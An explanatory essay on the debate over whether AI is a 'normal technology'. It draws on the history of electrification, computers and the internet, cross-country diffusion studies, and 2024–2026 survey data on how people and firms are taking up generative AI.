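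That surprise is evidence for faster progress, but it also shows that the model was unreliable. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why it had failed. Their methods put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. They assumed for these dates that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which they had not done consistently before August.

The authors would prefer that assumption to turn out to be false. In July they published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In November they called for an urgent pause or substantial slowing of frontier AI development, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

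## Views that fit neither camp

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt there is much middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. They regard each as a complete account of how technology affects society, and warn that mixing them may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". Some writers have combined the two views anyway. Others think both camps misdescribe AI, or object to the word "normal".

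### A normal economy and abnormal dangers

The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts the Knight Institute essay's account of the economy. In the history he draws from it, normal technologies caused a lot of turmoil. Railways, Standard Oil and AT&T brought bubbles or monopolies, the internal combustion engine displaced farm workers, and American coal mines were dangerous until regulation caught up. So neither a stock market crash nor a wave of redundancies would show that AI is abnormal.

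Thompson's evidence dates from May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising for radiologists, who had seemed easy to replace. Prospect reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in about 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. By June 2025 the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than when he said it. Thompson also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI cannot fully do any job that existed in 2022, not even translation or customer support.

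These facts fit the normal technology view, but they are only weak evidence against its rival, because AI companies could automate their own research while national unemployment stayed the same. Chollet's test is also very demanding, because a firm could dismiss half its translators without having a machine that can do any translator's entire job.

On AI's dangers, Thompson sides with those who consider the technology abnormal. Kapoor and Narayanan set out his reasoning in their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* He points to cyberattacks and biological threats, and expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many other fields. He thinks AI is exceptional because some of its abilities emerge without its developers knowing about them, though every general-purpose technology brings risks that are hard to foresee from past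 patterns. He also takes recursive self-improvement seriously, remarking that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. He cites the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who gives recursive self-improvement a 60% chance of arriving by 2028.

He can see why a government that considers AI normal would let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China. A government that considers it abnormal may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan think that policy would cost more and achieve less than investing in resilience.

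Thompson's two verdicts are consistent, because a hospital's slow procurement delays AI's effect on employment but does not delay an attacker, who needs nobody's approval, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. His point about unknown abilities is harder to assess. If developers don't know what a model can do, everyone should be less certain about the risks, but it does not follow that the undiscovered abilities are dangerous.

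### AI as a social technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that large models are, or are becoming, intelligent agents. The article appeared in Science a month before the two texts of April 2025. One of its four authors is James Evans, whose research on citations Narayanan and Kapoor use in their argument.

A cultural technology, such as writing, print or internet search, gives people access to what others have learned. A social technology, such as a market or a bureaucracy, summarises information so that large numbers of people can coordinate. A baker who sees the price of flour rise can buy less of it without knowing anything about the harvest. The price is useful because it leaves out almost everything, but this also means nobody can work out the state of the wheat fields from it. Bureaucracies also leave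 out detail when they sort citizens into categories. Farrell and colleagues argue that large models summarise written and visual culture in a similar way. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter relies on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

They expect AI's effects to differ from those of steam or electricity because AI summarises information and those technologies do not. One danger is that many people will rely on summaries with the same omissions. Before 2008, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where instability was building up. Similarly, an AI model could do serious damage while working as designed, even if it is not superintelligent and nobody misuses it.

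Models also tend to be more accurate in common situations than in rare ones. Suppose a housing charity uses a model to assess 1,000 cases, of which 950 are familiar and 50 are unusual. If the model is right in 98% of the familiar cases and half of the unusual ones, it makes 19 mistakes in familiar cases and 25 in unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 95.6%, but more than half its errors affect the 5% of clients with unusual cases. The same tendency could make writing and thought more uniform. Farrell and colleagues leave open whether it will, because people could also build models with different perspectives and have them debate each other.

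They also expect a conflict over money. Writers and publishers need each other, but each wants the other's contribution to be cheap. A few companies own the leading models, which may let them keep most of the gains. Libel laws and peer review for print, and deposit insurance for finance, came about only because people worked for them over a long time.

These are mostly hypotheses about where to look, but they matter to the wider debate because none depends on whether AI spreads in five years or 50. In Programmable Mutter, Farrell insists that this view is not a midpoint between the two camps. He borrows a joke from Cosma Shalizi, a co-author of the article, who wrote in 2010 that the "Singularity", when technological change escapes all prediction and control, had already happened and was called the Industrial Revolution. Farrell thinks it is still going on, as a "Slow Singularity". In his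 account, new technologies spread slowly because using them means reorganising society, and people fight over how to do that and who should benefit. If so, the speed of diffusion should depend on who has power as well as on how quickly people learn. Farrell says that Narayanan and Kapoor have few specific arguments about the social consequences, and admits that the social sciences are not ready to supply them.

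The article's description of the models is out of date. It said that more data and computing power would not turn them into agents, and that they "simply sample and generate text and images". Since then, Levent Alpöge has used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no earlier text contained, and volunteers in the Lean and Mathlib communities have certified it as correct. AI agents also often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day. The social argument can still hold, because bureaucracies consist of intelligent agents and still have blind spots.

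### Does technology drive its own effects?

Farrell's argument belongs to an older dispute over technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and produces its own social effects. *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. *Do Machines Make History?* (Heilbroner, 1967) revived the debate, arguing that under capitalism technical advance comes to resemble a process that runs by itself.

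Scholars of social shaping reply that people, interests and institutions decide what a technology becomes. Pinch and Bijker introduced the main concepts of this approach in *The social construction of facts and artefacts* in 1984. "Interpretative flexibility" means that different social groups see different things in the same object, and "closure" is the end of their disagreement. Their followers often cite the air-filled bicycle tyre, described briefly in *The Social Construction*. Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, since it was ugly and hard to engineer, and sporting cyclists did not care about vibration. The tyre won over sporting cyclists because it was faster. *The Social Construction of Technology* concludes more generally that design stops when the groups that matter accept that a thing works for them, whether or not it objectively works.

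The example only partly supports social shaping, since cyclists decided that speed mattered but not whether the tyre was fast. The approach also has trouble with the present. In *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary recalls the political theorist Langdon Winner's complaint that its concepts were useful for reconstructing past choices but "distinctly impotent" for current ones. Zachary observes that almost everyone outside the field talks about AI as a determinist would. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, presents AI as a force acting on American workers, but he then proposes a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, which makes sense only if people can choose how AI affects them.

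The AI Futures Project also combines the two positions. In *AI 2027*, competition between companies and countries leaves little room to stop, but which of the two endings occurs depends on a committee's vote. The group also calls for a pause, which it would have no reason to do if it thought the course was fixed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), likewise calls the coming transition "turbulent and inevitable" but says he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. Both are more deterministic about whether very powerful AI will arrive than about what happens afterwards.

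Narayanan and Kapoor call the rejection of determinism one of their core premises, and they have a good example in "What 2026 looks like", a forecast published in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of *AI 2027*. They consider its predictions about the technology eerily accurate and its predictions about social effects mostly wrong, which Kokotajlo has conceded. One forecast is limited evidence, but it counts against determinism, because if a technology determined its effects, someone who foresaw the technology so well should have foreseen the effects better.

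### Is slow diffusion a law?

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own wording nevertheless sounds deterministic. In their founding essay, they describe the speed of diffusion as "inherently limited" by how fast people, organisations and institutions can adapt, and state that the diffusion of general-purpose technologies "occurs over decades, not years". This is not technological determinism, because they attribute the delay to society. But a person can also be a determinist about institutions. If courts and hospitals always adapted at the same pace, nobody could do much to change how fast AI spreads.

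It is unfair to criticize Narayanan and Kapoor for treating a delay of several decades in AI's spread as a law, because they do not hold that view consistently. They expect human choices to affect the outcome. They note that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, and they are trying to identify reforms that would remove such barriers to AI. This implies that bad institutions can lengthen the delay and good reforms can shorten it.

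Without a general law of how technologies spread, the forecast in "AI as Normal Technology" depends on people continuing to behave much as they did with electricity, computers and the internet. Governments that feared falling behind a rival might behave differently, and three precedents are a small sample for ruling that out.

### Objections to the word "normal"

Lee Vinsel, who studies how people take up new technologies, considers the adoption of generative AI so far normal and even boring. He made this argument in a talk to historians in Madison, Wisconsin, which he published on 19 November in How to Think About Technology as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026). In his account, hype encourages people to experiment, early adopters show others what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is plainly useful and easy to learn. They come to trust their own experience more than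 the hype, and they stop using whatever doesn't work. Vinsel is confident that AI tools have already proved useful for historical research.

His claim is about adoption and gives no reason to worry less about risk. It also applies best where people choose their own tools. Vinsel notes that when managers force a tool on their staff, the managers are really the ones adopting it. An employee who finds the tool useless then cannot stop using it.

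In a talk to educators on 23 November, Watters insists that people can still refuse technology. She agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that people who predict doom attribute all agency to technology and none to humans. But she hears a similar inevitability in the word "normal", which to her implies that technology always moves towards progress. She cites *Forces of Production*, David Noble's history of how corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in post-war America. For her, the important question is who has the power to decide. Dotson (2015) connects the belief that some technologies are unavoidable with the antidemocratic side of technological determinism, which scholars had long recognised.

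Watters takes "normal" to mean mundane, which is unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, and she allows that her reading may be ungenerous. But describing AI's spread as diffusion does make refusal hard to see. A school that carefully considers chatbots and decides against them appears in the statistics as a non-user, just like a school that hasn't got round to them. Economists would probably describe both as lagging and look for the barrier to adoption.

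The legal scholar Paul Ohm is much happier with the word "normal". In a June 2026 review for Jotwell, he praises it for tempering grand claims and for putting the burden of proof on those who think AI will be unlike any earlier technology. Placing the burden there is reasonable in debates about forecasts, but it is less neutral in decisions about precautions, because whoever carries the burden loses whenever the evidence is unclear. Ohm shares some of Watters's worry about power. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience and say too little about how AI could strengthen companies that are already too powerful.

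Historical comparisons can also mislead by reassuring people. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) argues that people who are uncertain about the present tend to choose precedents that turned out tolerably, such as a nuclear arms race that the world survived. He rejects the popular comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project because winding down the bomb programme would not have crashed the stock market. He does not discuss the Knight Institute essay, but his warning applies to Thompson's list of normal disruptions, in which regulation catches up and attackers and defenders reach a new balance.

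In his Prospect article, Ethan Zuckerman agrees with most of the normal technology argument but objects to the word "normal" because AI fails so strangely. For about a day in May 2025, the chatbot Grok answered questions on all sorts of subjects with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suspected that an engineer had made a mistake in the system prompt, the hidden instructions a company sends with each user's question. Part of her evidence was Grok's account of those instructions, which Grok might have made up. In Zuckerman's 40 years of programming, people made the mistakes and the computer followed its instructions exactly, but he says even the makers of large models struggle to understand and constrain them.

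In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu suggests that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. He takes intelligence to be general and well adapted to its surroundings. Autonomous behaviour alone does not prove intelligence, he points out, because insects and plants also pursue goals without supervision. A system could therefore be dangerous because it is capable but badly adapted, long before it outperforms people at everything.

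Strange failures support the normal technology view's forecast of slow economic change but weaken its case that people can control AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe how Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations that its developers had apparently not anticipated. Failures like this give hospitals and banks good reason to adopt AI slowly, but they also make it harder to be confident that the methods people used to control earlier machines will work for AI.

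## What electricity, computers and the internet show about speed

Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction that AI will take decades to change the economy on the history of electricity, computers and the internet. For electricity, their Knight Institute essay relies on "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), in which the economic historian Paul David compared electric generators with computers. Electrification is the best documented of the three cases, and its delay is the easiest to explain.

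### From one big engine to many small motors

Thomas Edison's company opened the Pearl Street Station in New York on 4 September 1882. It was America's first commercial central power station, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Devine thinks a factory first used electricity to drive machinery about a year later (*From Shafts to Wires*, 1983).

In most factories of the time, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done. All the shafts turned all day even if few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a room or the whole factory.

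At first, factory owners replaced the engine and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one electric motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but its layout stayed the same.

In the 1890s some factories began giving each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. With this "group drive", a department could shut down by itself, and machines that did related work could stand together. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of those costs.

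The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead where the belts had been. Buildings could be lighter because their roofs no longer held up heavy machinery. Devine quotes a 1901 summary by the engineer F. B. Crocker, who found that output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

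National productivity took much longer to respond. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1899 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1899 = 100) |
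|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | About 78% | 220 | 107 |

(The 1919 share is from David and Wright. The other figures are from Devine, with the productivity indexes recalculated to start in 1899.)

In the first 20 years covered by the table, electric motors took over roughly half of the work of driving factory machinery, and output per hour rose by 28%. In the next ten years they took over roughly another quarter, and output per hour rose by 72%. Output per unit of capital had been falling since before electrification, and it kept falling until 1919, partly because many firms added motors to their old equipment instead of replacing it. Economists now call this kind of pattern, a dip followed by a rise, a productivity J-curve.

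The Knight Institute essay says factory owners found that electrification brought no substantial efficiency gains until they redesigned their factories. This was true of the early conversions, but by 1901 some owners had redesigned their factories and were already reporting large gains. A few firms can therefore benefit from a technology decades before the gains appear in national statistics. This somewhat supports the AI Futures Project's argument that the most aggressive adopters matter more than the average firm.

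### Why it took forty years

Engineers knew about the better design long before most factories used it. By 1904, according to Devine, most observers expected unit drive to replace other methods for nearly all large tools. Yet group drive still had vigorous defenders in 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

David and Wright attribute the delay largely to the cost of scrapping factories that still worked. Owners could design a new factory around electric motors, but those with a sound steam-era building had to write it off first. The redesign therefore spread mainly when firms built new plants, which many did in the 1920s.

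Two other changes helped. Electricity became much cheaper after 1914–17, as large regional utilities replaced generators in individual factories. This took politics as well as engineering, because the utilities first had to escape regulation by town governments. Labour also became more expensive, as war and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe. After 1920, industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright treat this rise in wages as a second and largely independent cause of the productivity surge.

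The 40 years between Pearl Street and the surge therefore reflect the age of American factories, utility regulation and a war, as well as the time people needed to learn to use motors. The delay might have been much shorter with cheaper power or an earlier building boom.

Britain electrified its factories later than the United States, but faster. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright explain that a latecomer can adopt a mature technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. But Britain gained less from electrification. Its manufacturing productivity grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, well below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that schooling was one reason, since American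 employers could hire many high-school graduates who learned new routines quickly.

### Computers and the internet

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, output per hour in American business grew by about 3.1% a year between 1950 and 1972 but by only 0.8% a year between 1988 and 1996, even though firms were spending heavily on computers. The Boston Fed's *Techno Babel* put computing and telecommunications equipment at a third of all business equipment investment.

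David describes three explanations that economists offered:

- **Poor measurement:** the statistics missed real improvements, such as being able to book a flight by telephone at any hour.
- **Overselling:** computers mattered less than enthusiasts thought. Daniel Sichel calculated that hardware and software added only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth between 1987 and 1993, because they were still a small part of the economy.
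- **A long transition:** firms had yet to reorganise around computers, as they once had to around motors.

David favoured the third. David and Wright point out that many firms used personal computers as terminals for their old mainframes, much as factories had attached motors to old shafts. Personal computers also produced better-looking reports but did little to change how departments worked together.

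Productivity growth picked up from 1997, to around 2% a year. When David wrote in January 2000, many economists were still waiting to see whether it would last. The timing supports the idea of a transition, but not one of fixed length. David and Wright estimate that by the late 1980s the American economy was about as computerised as its factories had been electrified at the start of the century. Electrification took about another 20 years to produce its surge in productivity, whereas the 1990s pickup came about ten years after Solow's remark.

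The internet is a closer precedent for AI because it could spread through telephone lines and computers that many people already had. In 1999 David and Wright expected working from home to save a lot of office space and transport. Many employers adopted it on a large scale only in 2020, when the pandemic left them little choice, although their staff had been adequately connected for years. The obstacle was in the organisations, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but employers overcame it within weeks once they had a strong enough reason.

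### How long technologies take to reach other countries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster. An earlier version of the study, quoted by the Foresight Institute, put the average at 47 years and found that a technology invented ten years later was adopted 4.3 years faster. This trend has to flatten eventually, because if it continued unchanged, a technology invented about 110 years after the average one in the study would reach every country on the day of its invention.

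The adoption lag is only the time a technology takes to arrive in a country. Some countries then use it much more than others. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated the two by fitting a curve to the use of each technology in each country. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, give a simplified version of the curve:

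*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*)

Here *y* is the logarithm of how much a country uses the technology, or produces with it, in year *t*. The technology was invented in year *τ*, and *D* is the adoption lag, so the bracket contains the number of years since the technology reached the country. The term *bt* is a steady long-run trend. Use grows fastest just after arrival and then slows, so researchers can estimate *D* from the curve's bend. Differences in *a* mostly reflect how intensively countries use the technology. Suppose two countries with equal incomes both got telephones in 1900, but the second always has half as many lines as the first. They have the same *D*, but the second country's curve is lower by ln 2, or about 0.69, in every year.

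| Study | Technologies and countries | Average lag | Intensity of use in poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comin and Hobijn | 15 and 166 | 45 years | Not reported in the summary |
| Comin and Mestieri | 25 and 139 | 42 years | 47% of the Western level |
| Fink and colleagues | 31 and 139 | 41 years | 53% of the level in advanced economies |

Fink and colleagues found that the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The true fall may be smaller, because a technology invented in 2005 is too new to show a 50-year lag. But Comin and Mestieri also found that lags shrank over the past two centuries, with the largest falls in poor countries.

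The gap between rich and poor countries in intensity of use, by contrast, widened, and it was larger for recent technologies than for those invented 200 years ago. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in diffusion account for 75% of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. Slow arrival contributed most to that growth in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use did in the twentieth. Fink and colleagues see signs that the intensity gap is now narrowing for post-2000 technologies.

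Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow the usual S-curve when researchers measure how much each adopter uses them. The share of adopters cannot exceed 100%, but the amount they use can keep growing.

These averages are not forecasts for AI in the United States. They include countries that received technologies long after the leaders did. They also measure how long a technology took to arrive, while the American delay with electricity was mostly between arrival and productive use. Measured by arrival, AI's lag is already short wherever people can open a chatbot.

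### Diffusion and national power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks diffusion also decides which countries become powerful. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that the balance of power shifts when one country spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy faster than its rivals, wherever the technology was invented. He thinks scholars pay too much attention to which country leads in new industries. In an interview with The Wire China, he argues that political leaders are making a similar mistake about AI, and that the United States is better than China at diffusing key technologies.

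Comin and Mestieri's results fit the economic part of this argument, since differences in how much countries used technologies explain much of the difference in their incomes. Britain's electrification suggests that a country's capacity for diffusion also has to include the skills and management needed to use a technology productively. British factories caught up with American ones in their share of electric drive even as they fell further behind in productivity. The argument about power is harder to test because great powers seldom overtake one another.

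Ding's thesis also gives governments a reason to remove barriers to adoption if they fear falling behind a rival. AI could then spread faster than electricity did, partly because politicians had learned from the history of electricity.

### How far the analogy reaches

A forecast based on past cases, which forecasters call a reference class, can change with the cases they choose. Electricity, computers and the internet are only three cases, and they are not independent, because the internet runs on computers and computers run on electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor also chose them with hindsight, knowing that they had succeeded and roughly how long they had taken. Economists' lists of general-purpose technologies also include the waterwheel, railways and lasers, and a different selection could give a different typical delay. David and Wright worried that such lists were getting too long, since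 history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

David and Wright warned against using electrification to predict the future of computers. They believed electrification showed that people were giving up on computers too early, but they thought the numerical resemblance between the two cases was more likely a coincidence than a sign of shared causes. They expected the future path of computers to depend on business and policy decisions not yet made. Even so, David wrote in 2000 that such changes typically take decades.

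AI avoids some of the causes of the earlier delays. Electricity needed power stations, wires, motors and eventually new factories, whereas an office worker can use AI on the computer already on her desk. Construction probably accounted for a large part of the 40-year delay, though nobody has worked out how much. But David's 1990 paper describes a difference that makes change slower. Factories wear out, which gives their owners an occasion to redesign them. A company's records and procedures do not wear out in the same way, so a firm can keep an outdated way of handling information indefinitely.

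AI can also help to install itself, which an electric motor could not do. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's records and teach the staff how to use it. How much time this saves depends on what is holding the firm back. Expert advice would have done little for most factory owners in 1904, because engineers already knew the better design and the owners were waiting for their buildings to wear out. AI's help saves much more time where the old equipment is itself software, because AI can then do the rebuilding. This may help explain why, as Narayanan told AI researchers in July 2026, the need to adapt has reached software engineering and AI research first.

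Narayanan and Kapoor again answer the point about installed networks by distinguishing access to a product from use of it, and the cross-country studies support them. Technologies now reach poor countries much sooner than they once did, but those countries still use them only about half as intensively as rich ones, even after allowing for differences in income. This is good evidence that most of a technology's diffusion can still lie ahead once access is wide, but it does not show that the rest takes decades. The sudden move to working from home in 2020 shows that it can sometimes take weeks.

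## How fast people and firms are taking up generative AI

In August 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). Less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 39% of them used generative AI, meaning AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. Personal computers had reached 20% three years after the first mass-market model, and the internet 20% after two years. But generative AI assisted only 0.5–3.5% of American working hours.

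People who expect rapid change tend to quote the first result, while Narayanan and Kapoor stress the second in their Knight Institute essay. They argue that the comparison with PCs leaves out how many hours people spent on each technology and how much more a PC cost. They think generative AI may even have spread much more slowly than PCs did, depending on the measure.

### The comparison with the personal computer

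In the February 2025 revision of their paper, Bick and colleagues separated use at work from use elsewhere. Outside work, adoption was 34% for generative AI and 5% for PCs. At work, it was 27% and 25%. Generative AI's lead therefore came almost entirely from use outside work, where a chatbot was free and a PC was expensive.

The comparison also depends on the launch date chosen for each technology. Bick and colleagues chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT. They dated the PC from the IBM PC of 1981, although three popular computers, including the Apple II, had gone on sale in 1977. An earlier date would make PC adoption look slower.

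Nobody can check Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that PCs spread faster than generative AI, because the 1984 government survey recorded whether workers used a computer but not for how long. The survey counted a secretary who typed on one all day the same as a manager who opened a spreadsheet once a month. The suggestion is plausible, since secretaries were among the heaviest early adopters.

Generative AI's lead in number of users has since grown. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, which the same economists update quarterly, put American use at 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, about three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet took seven years to reach 60%, and PCs took 22 years to reach 70%. Part of the apparent jump from 39% comes from a change in the survey. The economists reordered their questions and revised the August 2024 figure to 45%,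 according to a note on the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). The revision also raised use at work in late 2024 to about 32%, which would put generative AI somewhat ahead of the PC there too.

Outside the United States, the broadest count comes from OpenAI, which reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in December 2024. A weekly user may have asked only one question, so the count is good evidence of how many people use the technology but almost no evidence that they depend on it.

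### From hours to productivity

To estimate the share of work hours in which people use AI, Bick and colleagues asked how many days people had used it in the previous week and roughly how long they had used it on those days. Suppose someone works 40 hours over five days and uses AI on several of those days but not all, for between 15 minutes and an hour each day. Their AI use is then between 1.3% of the week's work hours (two days of 15 minutes) and 10% (four days of an hour). Combining these bounds for everyone, including people who never use AI, produced the range of 0.5–3.5%.

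The economists then assumed that AI makes people 25% more productive while they are using it, the median result of five randomised studies. A worker would produce in one assisted hour what otherwise takes 75 minutes, saving 15 minutes. Multiplying 25% by 0.5% and by 3.5% gives the labour productivity gain that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

In the newest figures from the same survey, AI assisted 6.3% of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Applying the 25% rate to that share gives a larger gain of about 1.6 percentage points.

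Since November 2024 the economists have also asked users how much longer their week's work would have taken without AI. Across all workers, including non-users, the reported savings equaled 1.4% of work hours in late 2024 and 2.2% by the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. Dividing 2.2% by the 6.3% of hours worked with AI implies that each of those hours now saves about 21 minutes, somewhat more than the original assumption.

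Saved hours do not turn into output one for one. In their 2025 revision, Bick and colleagues weighted each person's savings by wages, because an hour of a better-paid worker's time presumably produces more. This raised the estimated saving from 1.4% to 1.9%. They then multiplied by 0.57, labour's share of production costs, because extra labour adds less when the amount of equipment stays the same. This gave a potential output gain of 1.1%. If the wage pattern has not changed, the 2026 savings imply a gain of about 1.7%.

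The gain therefore grew by about 0.4 percentage points a year. That is more than the 0.25 points a year that Sichel estimated for computers, though he used a different method, and far less than the surge in American factories in the 1920s.

These are potential gains, based on people's own guesses, and people may not use the time they save to do more work. Employers report much smaller gains. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Both results could be true, because few executives could detect a gain of 1 or 2% among everything else that changes in three years.

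### Why estimates for firms range from 18% to 78%

Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a sample of American businesses whether they have recently used AI. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in late September and early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compared three of them at the end of 2025.

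| What the figure counts | Who answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | Businesses, to the Census Bureau | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Workers, to Bick and colleagues | 41% |
| Workers whose firm uses AI | Executives, to the Atlanta Fed | 78% |

All three kinds of figure can be right at once. Suppose an economy consists of 99 shops with five employees each and one company with 505. Only the company uses AI, and only 50 of its employees use it themselves. Then 1% of firms use AI, 50.5% of workers have an employer that uses it, and 5% of workers use it themselves. American employment is also concentrated in large firms. Those with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI the most.

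Allen thinks this difference in counting probably explains much of the gap, but it cannot explain most of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of a special Census Bureau survey from the same winter, also found that 18% of firms used AI. Weighting firms by number of employees raised the figure only to 32%, still less than half of what the executives reported. Allen also suggests that businesses may think the Census Bureau is asking about substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to say they are using AI. The executives' figure is best read as an upper limit on how many workers have access to AI through their employer.

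The wording of a survey question can also create or hide a trend. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census Bureau data that appeared to show AI use at large companies falling from about 14% to 12%. The Bureau then asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out tasks such as drafting emails. In November 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew the chart a year later and found that use at companies with at least 250 employees had risen from around 30% in February to 40.7% in October. Because the question changed, the two sets of figures can't be compared directly and it is unclear whether the dip was real, but the long decline that some people expected did not follow.

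The Bureau has since changed the question again because of an executive order. Since 19 October 2026, it has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. With this wording, some businesses that use chatbots may well answer no.

Payment records are firmer evidence of AI adoption than survey answers. More than half of the businesses in data from Ramp, a company that handles other firms' spending, were paying for an AI product in September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). But Ramp's customers may differ from other businesses, and this measure leaves out free tools, AI features inside other software, and how much each firm uses what it buys.

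Firms that use AI often use it narrowly. In the Census Bureau's special survey, 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms in the four countries they studied used AI, yet executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it. *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) cites official statistics showing that 52.7% of Canadian businesses still had no plans to use AI in 2026, although the share planning to use it had more than doubled since 2024.

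### Who uses it, and for what

Surveys of American workers agree more closely than surveys of firms do. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* reports that 45% used generative AI for their job in the second quarter of 2026. Gallup found that half of employees used AI at work in the first quarter and 28% used it frequently, as Stockton reported for Tom's Hardware. The Census Bureau's figure is about 55%, according to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* About a third of those users said AI took one to two hours off a given assignment. To convert this into hours per week and compare it with the savings above, we would need to know how many such assignments people have.

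In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation AI helped with. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". According to their summary of the same title, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026), at least a fifth of workers use AI in each of more than 80% of occupations. But fewer than 3% of tasks are ones where at least half the people who do them use AI, and the share doesn't exceed 70% for any task.

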